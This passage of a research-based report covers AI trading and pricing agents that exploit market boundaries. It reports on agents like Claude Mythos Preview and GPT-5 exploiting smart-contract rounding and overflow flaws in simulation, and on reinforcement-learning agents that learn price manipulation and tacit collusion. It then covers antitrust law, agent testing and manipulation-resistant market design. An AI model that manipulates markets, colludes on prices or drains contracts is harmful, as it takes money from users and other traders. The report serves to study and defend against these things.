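SCONE-bench also requires a minimum profit of 0.1 units of currency, so an agent that noticed a rounding error would get no credit unless it found a way to repeat or enlarge it.

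In a separate experiment, Xiao and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 search 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. In one contract, a function that should only have calculated a user's reward also added tokens to the user's balance. The agent called it repeatedly, then sold the tokens for a simulated profit of about $2,500. Repeating a small gain is the same strategy that works in the shop, although the flaw here was a programming mistake rather than a rounding error.

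The search was barely profitable. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total, and running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476.

### How agents did on rounding and overflow

These totals cover many kinds of fault, and the share that comes from rounding isn't known. SCONE-bench takes its cases from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of reproduced attacks. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 541 attacks from the same collection by cause. It attributes 32 percent to accounting errors, a category that includes rounding, lost precision and overflow, but also wrong fee formulas and broken business rules. The other attacks involved manipulated prices, missing access controls, unchecked inputs, and functions that attackers could call again before the first call had finished.

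Most of the $4.6 million came from two contracts. In at least one of them, the developers had set the parameters wrongly, and rounding was not involved.

Arithmetic matters more in the newer cases, because one of the 12 was Truebit, which lost about $26 million to an overflow in January 2026. An overflow happens when a number is too big for the space a program gives it and wraps around to a small one, as an old car's odometer returns to zero. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2026) explains that Truebit's price for a very large order could wrap around to almost nothing. Only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited this in the simulation. If they took anything close to what the real attacker did, this case makes up much of their totals.

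Rounding flaws seem to be harder for agents to notice than overflows. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested agents in early March 2026. All or nearly all of eight agent set-ups spotted an unchecked overflow from a recent real attack, but none of 26 spotted a flaw in another contract that depended on whether a number was rounded up or down. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it uses only one example of each flaw, in different contracts.

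An overflow can often be recognised from a single line of code, but an agent may have to work out how large a rounding error becomes at unusual balances and over many trades before it can tell that the error is dangerous. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) supports this explanation. Its auditing system, Heimdallr, combines language models with a mathematical solver. Heimdallr flagged the rounding flaw in Balancer's code from before the attack, while ordinary language-model auditors missed it.

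An agent that notices a flaw may still fail to profit from it. Peng and colleagues had five agents attempt to exploit 22 recent incidents, and all 110 attempts failed. Mythos Preview's perfect score came less than three months later, but on different incidents, with eight attempts at each and plenty of starting money. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the model.

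In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents were worse at repairing contracts than at attacking them. The set-up with the best exploit score, 43.7 percent, scored 23.4 percent when it had to block an attack without disrupting legitimate users. Another set-up blocked nearly 99 percent of attacks, but almost always by breaking the contract for everyone.

### Software fault or economic exploit

Experts disagree about the root cause of the Balancer attack. Trail of Bits names a rounding direction issue, while BlockSec names price manipulation made possible by lost precision. Agents also struggle with this distinction. Huang and colleagues found that the agents' most common mistake was labeling an accounting error as price manipulation, and they accept that the two can be hard to separate when a rounding error affects a swap.

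The argument for calling this a software fault is that nobody meant to offer the trades the attackers made. Balancer's pools were supposed to exchange tokens at close to their relative value, but the code failed to do that at tiny balances. Correct rounding would have left the rules of the market unchanged for everyone else. Huang and colleagues use a similar standard, classifying unclear cases by the smallest code change that would fix them. This view also makes the developers responsible. In *Bunni DEX Hack*, the law firm Dynamis LLP asks what Bunni's operators should have told users about the risk of bugs, and what standard of care they owed them.

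The argument for calling this an economic exploit is that the code did what its developers wrote, and they had chosen the rounding knowingly. They misjudged its consequences in a market where traders could shrink the balances and bundle many swaps together. *Price is Only the Symptom* (2026) argues that detection tools looking for familiar attack patterns or abnormal prices miss attacks on a protocol's own economic logic, such as the way it calculates shares. An economic change could also have prevented the loss without correcting the rounding. A high enough fee on each swap, or a minimum balance for each pool, would have made the error unprofitable to exploit, as a one-cent fee on every order does in the shop.

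For Balancer, the economic description explains more. The rounding had been in the code for four years, and it was worth exploiting only when balances were tiny and the operation could be repeated cheaply. Someone who checked each line against its specification could have found the rounding, as auditors did, without learning whether it was dangerous. The Truebit case is best described as a software fault, because no sensible seller would choose a price that drops to almost nothing when an order gets large enough, and a single order was enough to profit from it.

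## Whether agents in real markets would do the same

Most of the learning agents described so far traded in simulations. To conclude that such agents will exploit boundaries in real markets, one needs four premises:

1. The boundary exists in the market, and the profit from it is large relative to random price movements and costs.
2. The agent can gather enough experience to find the exploit, or can work it out from the rules.
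3. The behaviour survives rivals that the agent did not train with.
4. Fees, surveillance and the law do not remove the gain.

The Balancer attack met all four conditions, whether or not AI was involved. The rounding error was in live code that attackers could study, no rival had to cooperate, and the fees were tiny compared with what the attackers took. Learned high prices and price manipulation are harder cases.

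### A manipulation hidden by noise

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a trader who makes a round trip in 21 steps, starting and ending with no shares. Each order of v units permanently moves the market price by 0.0001 × v^0.1, so an order 20 times as large moves it only 35 percent further.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every order moves the price by one cent regardless of its size. A trader buys ten shares one at a time, paying $100.00 for the first and $100.09 for the last. The trader then sells all ten in one order at $100.10 and gains 55 cents.

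This is close to a boundary exploit because the price response almost jumps at zero, so even a tiny purchase moves the price noticeably. When the response is closer to proportional, the best manipulation uses a smaller position. However, the near-jump comes from how other traders react, not from a written rule.

The model also gives large orders a worse price, by 0.0003 per unit for each unit ordered. If the trader makes 20 equal purchases of a units and then sells everything at once, the expected profit is

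0.021 × a^1.1 − 0.126 × a²

The first term is the gain from pushing up the price and the second is the cost of order size. The best choice is to buy about 0.07 units per step, which earns 0.0005 on average.

The researchers trained a deep reinforcement learning agent on 500 practice round trips. Its inputs were its position, the time and the price, but not the equations. They compared it with a model-based method that used the correct equations but estimated the parameters from 500 or 5,000 practice orders. The table shows average profits, in ten-thousandths, on new round trips.

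| Volatility | Learning agent | Model-based, 500 orders | Model-based, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.002) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |
| Intermediate (0.003) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| High (0.0168) | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 |

The learning agent's profit was statistically significant at low and intermediate volatility. The model-based method beat the agent at low volatility, but only with ten times as much data. At high volatility, no method earned a statistically significant profit, not even one that used the true parameters.

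Only the high level of volatility comes from real data, on Microsoft shares in April 2018. Noise at that level leaves the expected profit intact but makes it very hard to detect. If the agent still earned 0.0005 on average, it would need about 30,000 round trips to distinguish its profit from luck. Each round trip represents 0.39 of a trading day, so completing them one after another would take more than 45 years.

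Trading fees could eliminate the profit. By the formula above, a fee of 0.0003 per unit traded would make 20 equal purchases and one sale unprofitable at any size. A one-unit order in the model already incurs a charge at least that large.

It's also unclear how much the agent discovered for itself. Its reward counted money spent on purchases as income, so over a complete round trip, and before discounting, the profitable manipulation scored worse than not trading. When the researchers reversed the sign, which makes the reward nearly match the real cash flow, the agent sold first and bought back at the end, which is equally profitable in this model. But the agent had traded in the same pattern under the original reward, so something other than profit may explain it. The reward was discounted, which favours trades that score well early on. The round-trip rule then forced the agent to close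 its position in the last step, which produced the single large order that the manipulation needs.

### Ten thousand years of practice

Q-learning sellers typically need hundreds of thousands or millions of rounds to settle on high prices, and deep reinforcement learning can take as many. In *By Fair Means or Foul*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024) trained groups of three or five sellers for 10,000 episodes of 365 steps, or 3.65 million price decisions per seller. A shop would need 10,000 years to make that many decisions at one a day, seven years at one a minute, and six weeks at one a second. The 500 practice round trips in Tsaknaki and colleagues' study correspond to about nine months of trading.

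A firm can shorten the wait by training its agent in a simulator, but then the agent may learn the simulator's quirks. The sellers of Schlechtinger and colleagues ended above even the monopoly price of 1.50, on average, and the rule for changing prices probably contributed. Each seller picks a change from a list of seven, and the simulator calculates

new price = ln(1 + e^(old price + change))

The formula keeps prices above zero but also pushes them up. A seller at the competitive price of 1.01 that chooses "no change" moves to 1.32, and one that chooses to cut by 0.14 moves to 1.22. Only the −2 change lowers the price, to 0.32. A seller therefore can't stay near the competitive price even if that would earn it the most. The researchers also tried longer lists of changes, which may give sellers finer control. Hiding rivals' prices from the sellers made little difference, which is further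 evidence against retaliation, since a seller can't respond to a price cut it doesn't see.

A language-model agent that reads the rules may not need practice to exploit them. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 of the newer SCONE-bench cases. In an earlier search for unknown flaws, however, running one model cost nearly as much as it earned in simulation.

Reading helps an agent most where the rules are written down in full, as they are for rounding points, fee thresholds, deadlines and measurement windows. An agent has to learn from data how far a purchase will move the price or how a rival will respond to a price cut, because no rulebook lists these. Noise and slow feedback therefore protect a market much better against exploits that depend on such responses than against exploits of written rules.

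### Rivals from outside the training run

An agent doesn't need familiar rivals for an exploit that depends only on the market's own rules. Someone else may find a rounding error first, but the agent can profit from it without anyone's cooperation. To profit from high prices, however, each seller needs the others to keep their prices high as well.

Simulated high prices often don't last when sellers face different rivals. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze the strategies of trained Q-learning sellers and re-matched them, the sellers lost most of their excess price. In simulations by Keppo and colleagues, language-model sellers raised prices less than half as much when they differed in patience, data or algorithm.

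This is less reassuring if the agents keep learning. When the re-matched sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study did so, they regained most of their lost profits within tens of thousands of rounds. Ten thousand rounds take 14 months for a shop that reprices every hour, but less than three hours for a program that bids every second. Rivals in a slow market may change their software or leave before prices recover. In a fast market, prices could recover after the end of a test that pairs an agent with unfamiliar rivals for only a few minutes.

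People can also disrupt algorithms' high prices. In the pricing experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), between 45 and 86 percent of participants, depending on the version and stage, handed their decisions to an algorithm that colludes when it plays against itself. But there was only limited evidence that the algorithm made markets more collusive, because people repeatedly overrode it or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it. According to the study, this may be a lower bound on the risk, since firms that expect an algorithm to raise their profits would adopt it more often.

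### Petrol stations and online shops

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, couldn't observe which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in each station's pricing. A station might adopt software because its market was already changing, so they used adoption by its brand's headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

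Adoption raised profit margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. A 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues put the increase at 28 percent in two-station markets where both adopted, and found no change where only one did.

Better forecasting alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it should also raise profits at a station without competitors. According to Schlechtinger and colleagues, margins rose only after a delay, which the petrol researchers took as a sign that the algorithms had learned to coordinate. The delay could also have occurred because staff needed time to trust the software or adjust its settings. The researchers didn't see the software, so they can't tell whether the stations used learning agents, fixed rules or a shared supplier's recommendations.

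Evidence from online shopping is mixed. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports Musolff's earlier finding that repricing programs on Amazon go through cycles that lead competitors to raise their prices. But the paper's own evidence suggests that prices may be lower when algorithms set advertising bids as well as prices.

These studies support the claim that algorithms can change prices in real markets. They don't isolate the effect of a price step or any other boundary, so they can't show that algorithms change prices by exploiting one.

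### Price-fixing law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies only if competitors have agreed on something, so two firms that charge the same high price haven't broken it if each decided independently. Schlechtinger and colleagues report that under German and European law, too, a high price is generally legal if nobody can identify any coordination. Two Q-learning sellers that drift to a high price without communicating would therefore probably not break these laws, even if they punish each other's price cuts.

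Most US cases concern software that several competitors share. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, August 2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that competing Las Vegas hotels did not give guests a case merely by each licensing the same pricing software. The hotels were free to reject its recommendations. The US Supreme Court declined in April 2026 to review the decision (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

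In July 2026, the Third Circuit reached a different result in a case about Atlantic City casino-hotels and software from the same company. It allowed the guests' lawsuit to proceed in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), this was the first time a federal appeals court had let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss.

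The guests alleged that the hotels continuously fed private data on prices and bookings into the software, knowing that their competitors did the same. The hotels allegedly accepted 90 percent of its recommendations. They could override a price, but the supplier reserved overrides for extreme circumstances and scored each hotel on how often it used them. According to the complaint, room revenue rose by about 22 percent between 2017 and 2019 while occupancy fell by 8 percent. At this stage the court had to assume that the allegations were true, so the guests still have to prove them.

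The Third Circuit confirmed that similar prices alone don't prove an agreement. Plaintiffs also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. Learning agents complicate the test for irrational conduct, because a Q-learning seller that stopped exploring too early can seem to act against its own interests without having agreed to anything. The exchange of private data is better evidence of an agreement, because poor learning doesn't explain it.

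The court also noted that AI tools adapt to new data, so collusion could begin long after firms adopt them. A firm that checks its agent only on the day the agent starts trading could miss collusion that begins later.

### Newer laws on pricing algorithms

Since 1 January 2026, California antitrust law has restricted common pricing algorithms. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16729* defines these as any method used by two or more persons that uses competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. It is illegal to use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or for a user or distributor to coerce someone else into adopting a recommended price. Alston & Bird (2025) point out that the ban on coercion doesn't require an agreement and that the law doesn't define "coerce".

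Two shops might fit this definition if they give the same language model their competitors' public prices. They would break the law only if they also conspired or one of them coerced someone. A seller that is the only user of its agent falls outside the definition, however high its prices are.

The bill behind this law, California's *AB 325* (2025), also made it easier to sue. A complaint must show that a conspiracy is plausible, but it no longer needs facts that tend to rule out independent action. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* reports that the maximum criminal fine for a company rose from $1 million to $6 million per violation, or twice the gain or loss if that is greater. Leaving aside private lawsuits, a fine of twice the gain removes the expected profit only if the company has at least a 50% chance of paying it.

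In June 2026, drivers used California's new algorithmic pricing law to sue the software company Kalibrate and several petrol retailers. In *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says*, Rico (2026) describes their claim that one of Kalibrate's tools helps nearly all the stations in an area make large price increases at the same time. The retailers run more than 1,700 stations in California, and the drivers estimate in their lawsuit that each extra cent per gallon across the state costs drivers $134 million a year. These are allegations, and the case relies only on state law, as ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* explains.

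Some states have banned certain kinds of rent-setting software without requiring proof of a conspiracy. New York's ban covers software that recommends rents using data other than the user's own. RealPage, which makes such software, is challenging the ban as a violation of free speech. Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* reported in January 2026 that the state had agreed not to enforce the ban against RealPage or its customers until a court ruled on RealPage's request to block it. A similar law took effect in Connecticut that month, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*. RealPage has also settled a federal lawsuit that accused it of helping landlords raise rents, but Rico reports that several states are still pursuing their own cases.

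These laws and cases mostly target shared software and shared data. They do little to remove the profit when separate agents learn to set high prices from public information, as they do in most of the simulations.

### Manipulation without an intention

Market manipulation often requires intent, though it doesn't require an agreement. US commodities law, for example, includes the intent to cancel in its definition of spoofing. A reinforcement learning agent that cancels its orders because doing so has earned more reward has no obvious intent of that kind. Tsaknaki and colleagues warn that such agents may challenge rules designed around human intent and accountability.

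A regulator can still examine the people behind the agent. They chose its reward, and they may have seen the pattern in its trades and let it continue. If a trader holds a large contract tied to a benchmark and rewards an agent for the contract's value, the reward is evidence of what the trader wanted.

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation relies less on intent. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A separate EU law requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have effective controls to prevent their systems from being used for market abuse, so a firm can't simply blame its software.

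Several parties may be liable for one agent's behaviour. The Atlantic City guests sued both the hotels and their software supplier, and California's law covers anyone who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm. The Third Circuit rejected the argument that the claim failed at this stage because the hotels could override the software. Human approval is a weak defence if people accept nearly everything the agent recommends.

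### Before an agent trades

To settle these questions, a firm needs to observe what its agent does. Asking the agent whether it plans to manipulate the market isn't enough, because an agent's written plans are weak evidence of its strategy.

A firm should first test its agent against unfamiliar rivals, including simple scripts, different learning algorithms and agents that keep learning. If prices are high only when the agent meets copies of itself, the firm knows which combination to avoid. The firm should also force the rivals to cut their prices and watch how the agent responds. Agents that keep learning after launch need the same tests at regular intervals, because their behaviour on the first day is a poor guide to how they will behave a million rounds later.

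The firm should then list the boundaries in the markets where the agent will trade and apply the boundary test to each one. If it finds an exploit, it can decide whether the exploit is legitimate. Some limits are worth setting in advance:

- a maximum number of near-identical small orders in one batch
- no trading in a benchmark's measurement window while the firm holds a large contract tied to that benchmark, unless a person approves it
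- a minimum order size for each market, so that the agent can't profit from amounts that round to zero
- a cap on orders that the agent places and then cancels shortly before a batch closes.

These limits can block legitimate trades, since traders often have good reasons to trade near a deadline or split an order. The firm can set the limits loosely at first and tighten them where it finds problems in testing.

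Logs should contain enough detail to replay a decision: the data the agent saw, its instructions or reward, the model version, the market rules in force and every order it sent, including cancelled ones. An investigator can then rerun the decision with one boundary or one rival's price changed. The logs should also show where the data came from, because the use of competitors' private data could be evidence that prices were agreed rather than set independently.

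One named person should be responsible for the agent. That person needs to understand the markets it trades in, receive the test results, approve changes to its reward or instructions, and have the authority to stop it immediately, even while it is making money.

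## Market rules that resist exploitation

A firm can test its own agent, but a market operator has to write rules for every agent that might trade in the market, including ones nobody has built yet. The operator therefore needs to know the most that any strategy could gain from a boundary, which is much more informative than what one agent happened to gain.

### What resistance means

A market rule resists exploitation up to an amount B if no strategy can gain more than B from the boundary, where

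gain from the boundary = highest profit with the boundary − highest profit without it

Both terms cover every strategy open to a participant with a given amount of money and information, facing the same rivals. Suppose the token shop limits each customer to ten orders. B is then $50 if the shop rounds to the nearest whole token, 50 cents if it rounds to the nearest hundredth, and zero if it always rounds down. Without the order limit, B has no bound under the first two rules.

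An agent's profit sets a lower limit on B. If an agent makes $30 from a boundary, B is at least $30. If it makes nothing, B could still be any size, because the agent may have searched badly. For example, a Q-learning buyer that can order only multiples of $10 finds no profit in the token shop, although a $5 order would double its money.

Resistance also differs from exploitability, a common measure in game theory. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) defines exploitability as the most that any participant could gain by changing only its own strategy. It is zero in a Nash equilibrium. If the token shop rounds to the nearest whole token and every customer places ten $5 orders, exploitability is zero because no customer can do better, yet the shop loses $50 to each customer.

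### Finer steps and fees

A finer step shrinks the gain from each crossing of a boundary, but agents can respond by crossing more often, so it limits the total gain only if something also limits the number of crossings. Finer price steps also make it cheap to jump the queue and give learning agents more prices to try. They don't reduce profits that come from timing.

A fee removes the profit if it is at least as large as the gain from one crossing. When the token shop rounds to tenths, a buyer gains at most 50 cents per order, so a 50-cent fee is enough. But a customer who wants only $2 of tokens then pays 25 percent extra. Agents can also bundle many crossings under one fee, as the Balancer attackers did.

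An exchange can also charge traders for arriving late. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (Mastrolia and Xu, 2024) models a batch auction in which the fee rises with a trader's arrival time. The fee can't rise too far, because traders could use an ordinary continuous market instead. Traders who arrive late for a good reason, such as fresh news, also have to pay it.

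### Random closing times

Suppose a trader has a contract that pays $2,000 more if a share's closing price is higher than it should be. Holding the price up costs $100 a second. If the trader knows the closing second, it can hold the price up for just that second, spending $100 and making a profit of $1,900.

Now suppose the exchange draws the closing time evenly from a window of R seconds. A trader who holds the price up from the start of the window until the close does so for an average of R/2 seconds, at an average cost of 50R dollars. This stops being profitable once R exceeds 40.

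However, the trader doesn't have to start at the beginning. It can wait until x seconds of the window remain, and hold the price up only if the market is still open. This happens with probability x/R, and the trader then pays for x/2 seconds on average. Its expected profit is

(x/R) × (2,000 − 50x)

which is highest at x = 20, where it equals 20,000/R.

| Window (R) | Hold from the start | Hold only in the last 20 seconds |
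|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 40 seconds | $0 | $500 |
| 60 seconds | −$1,000 | $333 |
| 120 seconds | −$4,000 | $167 |

Closing the market at a random time within a 60-second window stops the obvious attack, but a trader who waits can still exploit the close without ever losing money. Since every second is equally likely to be chosen, the close becomes more and more likely as the window runs out. If the market is still open with 20 seconds left, the chance that it closes in the next second is one in 20.

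The exchange could instead close the market with a constant 5 percent chance each second. Each second of holding would then cost $100 and earn an expected $100 (5 percent of $2,000), so no starting time is profitable. Since a market can't stay open forever, suppose it always closes by the 60th second. A trader can wait for that second, but the market is still open by then only 4.8 percent of the time, so the expected profit is about $92. No strategy in the example has a higher expected profit. This maximum is less than a third of what the evenly drawn 60-second window allows, and the auction lasts 19 seconds on average instead of 30.

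The bound depends on the size of the contract, which the exchange may not know. It also assumes that the price returns to its earlier level as soon as the trader stops paying. If one large order moved the price for a full minute, a random close within that minute would offer little protection.

Random rounding can also stop traders from exploiting a rounding rule. The token shop could round half a token up to a whole one or down to zero with equal probability, so that every order breaks even on average. Random rules work only if traders can't predict the draw or cancel after seeing it. If buyers could cancel, a $5 order for half a token would gain $2.50 on average.

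In Mastrolia and Xu's model, a seller does best by arriving at the last of ten time steps, after seeing everyone else's orders. If the seller underestimates the share's value, its late order pushes the price further from that value. When the chance of the market closing one step early was raised from 7 to 8 percent, the seller moved from step ten to step nine, the latest step at which it could be sure of trading. The average squared price error fell by only 0.8 percent, and with a 50 percent chance of an early close it was larger than with none.

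In the simulations of *Strategic Bidding Wars in On-chain Auctions* (2023), last-minute bidders did well by revealing their bids too late for rivals to respond. An uncertain ending time could hurt these bidders because they sometimes failed to bid before the auction closed.

### Evidence from exchanges

According to Mastrolia and Xu, the London Stock Exchange adds a random period of 30 seconds to its opening and closing auctions, and Cboe's periodic auctions close at a random moment within 100 milliseconds.

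*How should we ring the closing bell?* (Dyhrberg, Félez-Viñas and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on such rules, covering 45 exchanges that changed how they set closing prices over a 17-year period. Random closing times improved market quality and reduced the estimated risk of manipulation. The estimate relies on patterns in prosecuted cases, so it could miss traders who manipulate prices in new ways.

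*Does Random Auction Ending Curb Stock Price Manipulation?* (2023) reports similar results from three share markets. After these markets introduced random endings, sudden price dislocations became less likely at the end of auctions. On the one exchange with order data, traders also changed the timing of their orders and cancellations, which supports the idea that the random ending caused the improvement.

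Measures to stabilise prices had the largest effect of the four auction features that Dyhrberg and colleagues compared. Some exchanges limit how far the closing price can move, and others extend the auction if it moves too far. A limit caps the gain from every strategy, whatever its timing. If the $2,000 contract covers 1,000 shares, the trader needs to move the price by $2. A limit of 5 cents would cap the gain at $50, which is less than the cost of holding the price for one second. But the limit also stops the closing price from fully reflecting real news that justifies a larger move.

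Hong Kong's stock exchange lacked these protections when it introduced a closing auction in 2008. The auction had a fixed deadline, and traders could submit prices from one ninth of the last price to nine times that price. On 9 March 2009, two seconds before the deadline, someone placed an order to sell 4.7 million HSBC shares. The price dropped from HK$37 to HK$33, and the shares opened the next day at HK$37.25. The exchange abandoned the auction later that month.

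*Sniping to Manipulate Closing Prices in Call Auctions* (Suen and Wan, 2010) reports that unusually large orders and price changes occurred in the last five seconds of closing call auctions, and were more common on days when certain contracts tied to the closing price expired. *Call auction design and closing price manipulation* (Park, Suen and Wan, 2022) reports that prices also reversed more strongly overnight after those expiry days.

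Hong Kong brought back the closing auction in 2016 with extra protections. The South China Morning Post's *Five things to know about Hong Kong stock market’s new closing auction* explains that the auction now ends at a random moment within a two-minute period, during which traders can't change or cancel orders. *Callable bull/bear contracts, call auction sessions, and price manipulations* (2020) found that the new version reduced manipulation more than the old one. The exchange made several improvements at once, so this comparison can't show how much the random ending contributed.

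### Averages and ramps

Before and after the 2008 auction, Hong Kong set the closing price by taking the median of five prices at 15-second intervals. If the HSBC order had affected only the last price, four of the prices would have been HK$37 and one HK$33. The mean would have been HK$36.20, but the median would still have been HK$37. A manipulator has to move at least three of the five prices to move the median.

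Suen and Wan found that, on average, the auction produced more informative closing prices than the median method, but less informative ones on days when traders had a strong incentive to manipulate them. Their paper calls the median method a "random closing procedure", but the method used five fixed times, so this is evidence about averaging rather than random timing.

In 2005, Athens made the opposite change, replacing an average price with a closing auction. *Market abuse under different close price determination mechanisms* (Alexakis, Pappas and Skarmeas, 2021) used data that identified individual investors and found that manipulation fell but didn't end. Some of it moved to the reference price, the last price before the auction. Exchanges commonly measure their price limits from this price, so a manipulator who shifts it shifts the limits too.

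Averaging can also remove the incentive to move income between tax periods. If the tax rate is 40 percent on the first 50 coins earned in a period and 10 percent on the rest, an agent that earns 100 coins over two periods pays 40 in tax if it splits them evenly but only 25 if it earns them all in one period. If the government instead applies the rates to the agent's average income and charges the resulting tax for each period, the agent pays 40 either way.

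With more than two periods, the agent can adapt. The next table shows the total tax over four periods if the government averages income over periods 1 and 2, and separately over periods 3 and 4.

| Income in each period | Tax without averaging | Tax with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 80 | 80 |
| 100, 0, 100, 0 | 50 | 80 |
| 100, 100, 0, 0 | 50 | 50 |

Averaging income across periods stops the agent from saving tax by alternating its income every period, but it can save just as much by alternating every two periods. Averaging over more periods forces it to shift income further in time. Averaging over all the periods would remove the gain completely, but nobody would know their final tax bill until the end.

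Another way to smooth a boundary is to replace a sudden drop with a ramp. This reduces the loss from crossing the boundary slightly, but it can also lead agents to aim closer to it. The generator with a $140 limit, whose exploration moves its bids by up to $5, did better by aiming for $135 because the market operator cut any bid over the limit to $40. If the operator instead deducted a dollar from $140 for each dollar over the limit, the generator would aim for exactly $140 and earn $97.50 on average instead of $95.

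### Attacking the rules before launch

Before launching a market, the operator can train agents to attack its rules. The operator should first list the boundaries in the rules, including any created by its own fixes. It can then train several agents to attack each boundary and reward them for what they gain by exploiting it, not for ordinary trading profit.

The attackers need a wide enough choice of actions. In the closing-price example with a 60-second window, an attacker that can only hold the price throughout or do nothing will learn to do nothing. An attacker that can also choose when to start will find the $333 profit. Both attackers learn the best action available to them, but a test using only the first would miss the weakness.

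Operators should also run the boundary test, varying the size and timing of each step, and pair each attacker with participants from other training runs.

If the market is simple enough, the operator can calculate the best attack exactly by freezing the other participants' strategies and working backwards from the last moment. This gives an upper limit on the attacker's gain, but only in that model and against those rivals. The calculation can uncover attacks that simpler tests miss, as it did when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze their trained Q-learning sellers.

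In larger markets, an exact calculation may be impossible, so the operator has to judge the rules by interpreting failed attacks. It can check its attackers by giving them a version of the market with a known flaw, such as a fixed closing time. If they can't exploit that flaw, their failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist. Even if 30 good attackers, trained independently, all fail, the true success rate for attackers of that kind could be almost 10 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of attacker, which may succeed more often.

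Simulations with language models are a cheap way to compare some rules. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* describes a simulated eBay-style auction. When the closing time was fixed, the models waited until the last moments to bid, but they changed their behaviour when late bids extended the auction. The ranking of the two closing rules matched data from human bidders. Such a test can suggest which of two rules will lead to more last-minute bidding, but it doesn't measure how much a determined attacker could gain.

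### Software that designs the rules

An operator can also let software choose the rules. In automated mechanism design, a program searches for the rule that scores best on some objective once participants have adapted to it. Mastrolia and Xu solve a small problem of this kind when they choose the chance of an early close, knowing that the seller will respond. *The AI Economist* does the same on a larger scale by training a tax planner and taxpayers together.

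Corecco and colleagues want to do this for markets with very many participants, where calculating each one's strategy would take too long. They replace the individuals with a continuous crowd of similar participants. Their program repeats three steps:

1. It simulates how the crowd improves its strategies under the current rule.
2. It calculates how a small change to the rule would affect where the crowd ends up.
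3. It changes the rule in the direction that improves the objective.

The error from using a crowd provably shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of participants, so going from 100 to 10,000 participants reduces the bound on the error by 90 percent. The proof covers a type of repeated batch auction even though its outcomes jump. In experiments, the auctions that the program designed raised substantially more revenue than first-price auctions.

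A rule that raises more revenue isn't necessarily harder to exploit. A crowd of participants who are each too small to affect the market alone is a poor model of manipulation, because a trader who moves a closing price relies on being large. The rule also depends on which equilibrium the simulated participants reach, and real participants might reach a different one.

An operator could address the first problem by subtracting the best attacker's gain from the program's objective. The program would then have to train new attackers as it changes the rule, or the rule would resist only the old ones. Even if all the attackers failed, the rule might still be exploitable.

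### Agents that cannot collude

A regulator could restrict which agents may trade in a market instead of changing the market itself. Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that a broad class of learning algorithms can't keep prices high in the standard two-seller market.

Their definition relies on δ-dominated actions. An action is δ-dominated if a single alternative would have earned more in at least a share 1 − δ of past rounds, which is 99 percent of them when δ is 0.01. A domination-avoiding agent eventually plays such actions only rarely. For any ε above zero, there is a δ above zero such that, in the long run, the agent plays δ-dominated actions in at most a share ε of rounds, whatever its rivals do.

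When all the sellers are of this type, they abandon high prices one after another. On the 15-price grid of Calvano and colleagues, 1.66 earns more than 1.97 against every price the rival can charge, so both sellers eventually stop charging 1.97. Other high prices made sense only against a rival that charged 1.97, so the sellers drop those next, and so on. They drop very low prices in a similar way.

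The theorem applies to two identical sellers and a finite price grid that includes the Nash price or prices on both sides of it. Under these conditions, the share of rounds with prices within two grid steps of the Nash price tends to 100 percent. On the 15-price grid, prices would end between about 1.40 and 1.55, which is at most 0.17 on the price index. With one-cent steps, they would end within two cents of the Nash price.

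Many standard algorithms qualify, including multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards actions that have earned more. Agents with no internal regret also qualify. An agent can remember past prices, as long as it distinguishes a finite number of situations and runs a separate qualifying algorithm for each one. Q-learning doesn't qualify when it gives weight to future profits, because it may then keep choosing a price that loses money now if it estimates that doing so will earn more later.

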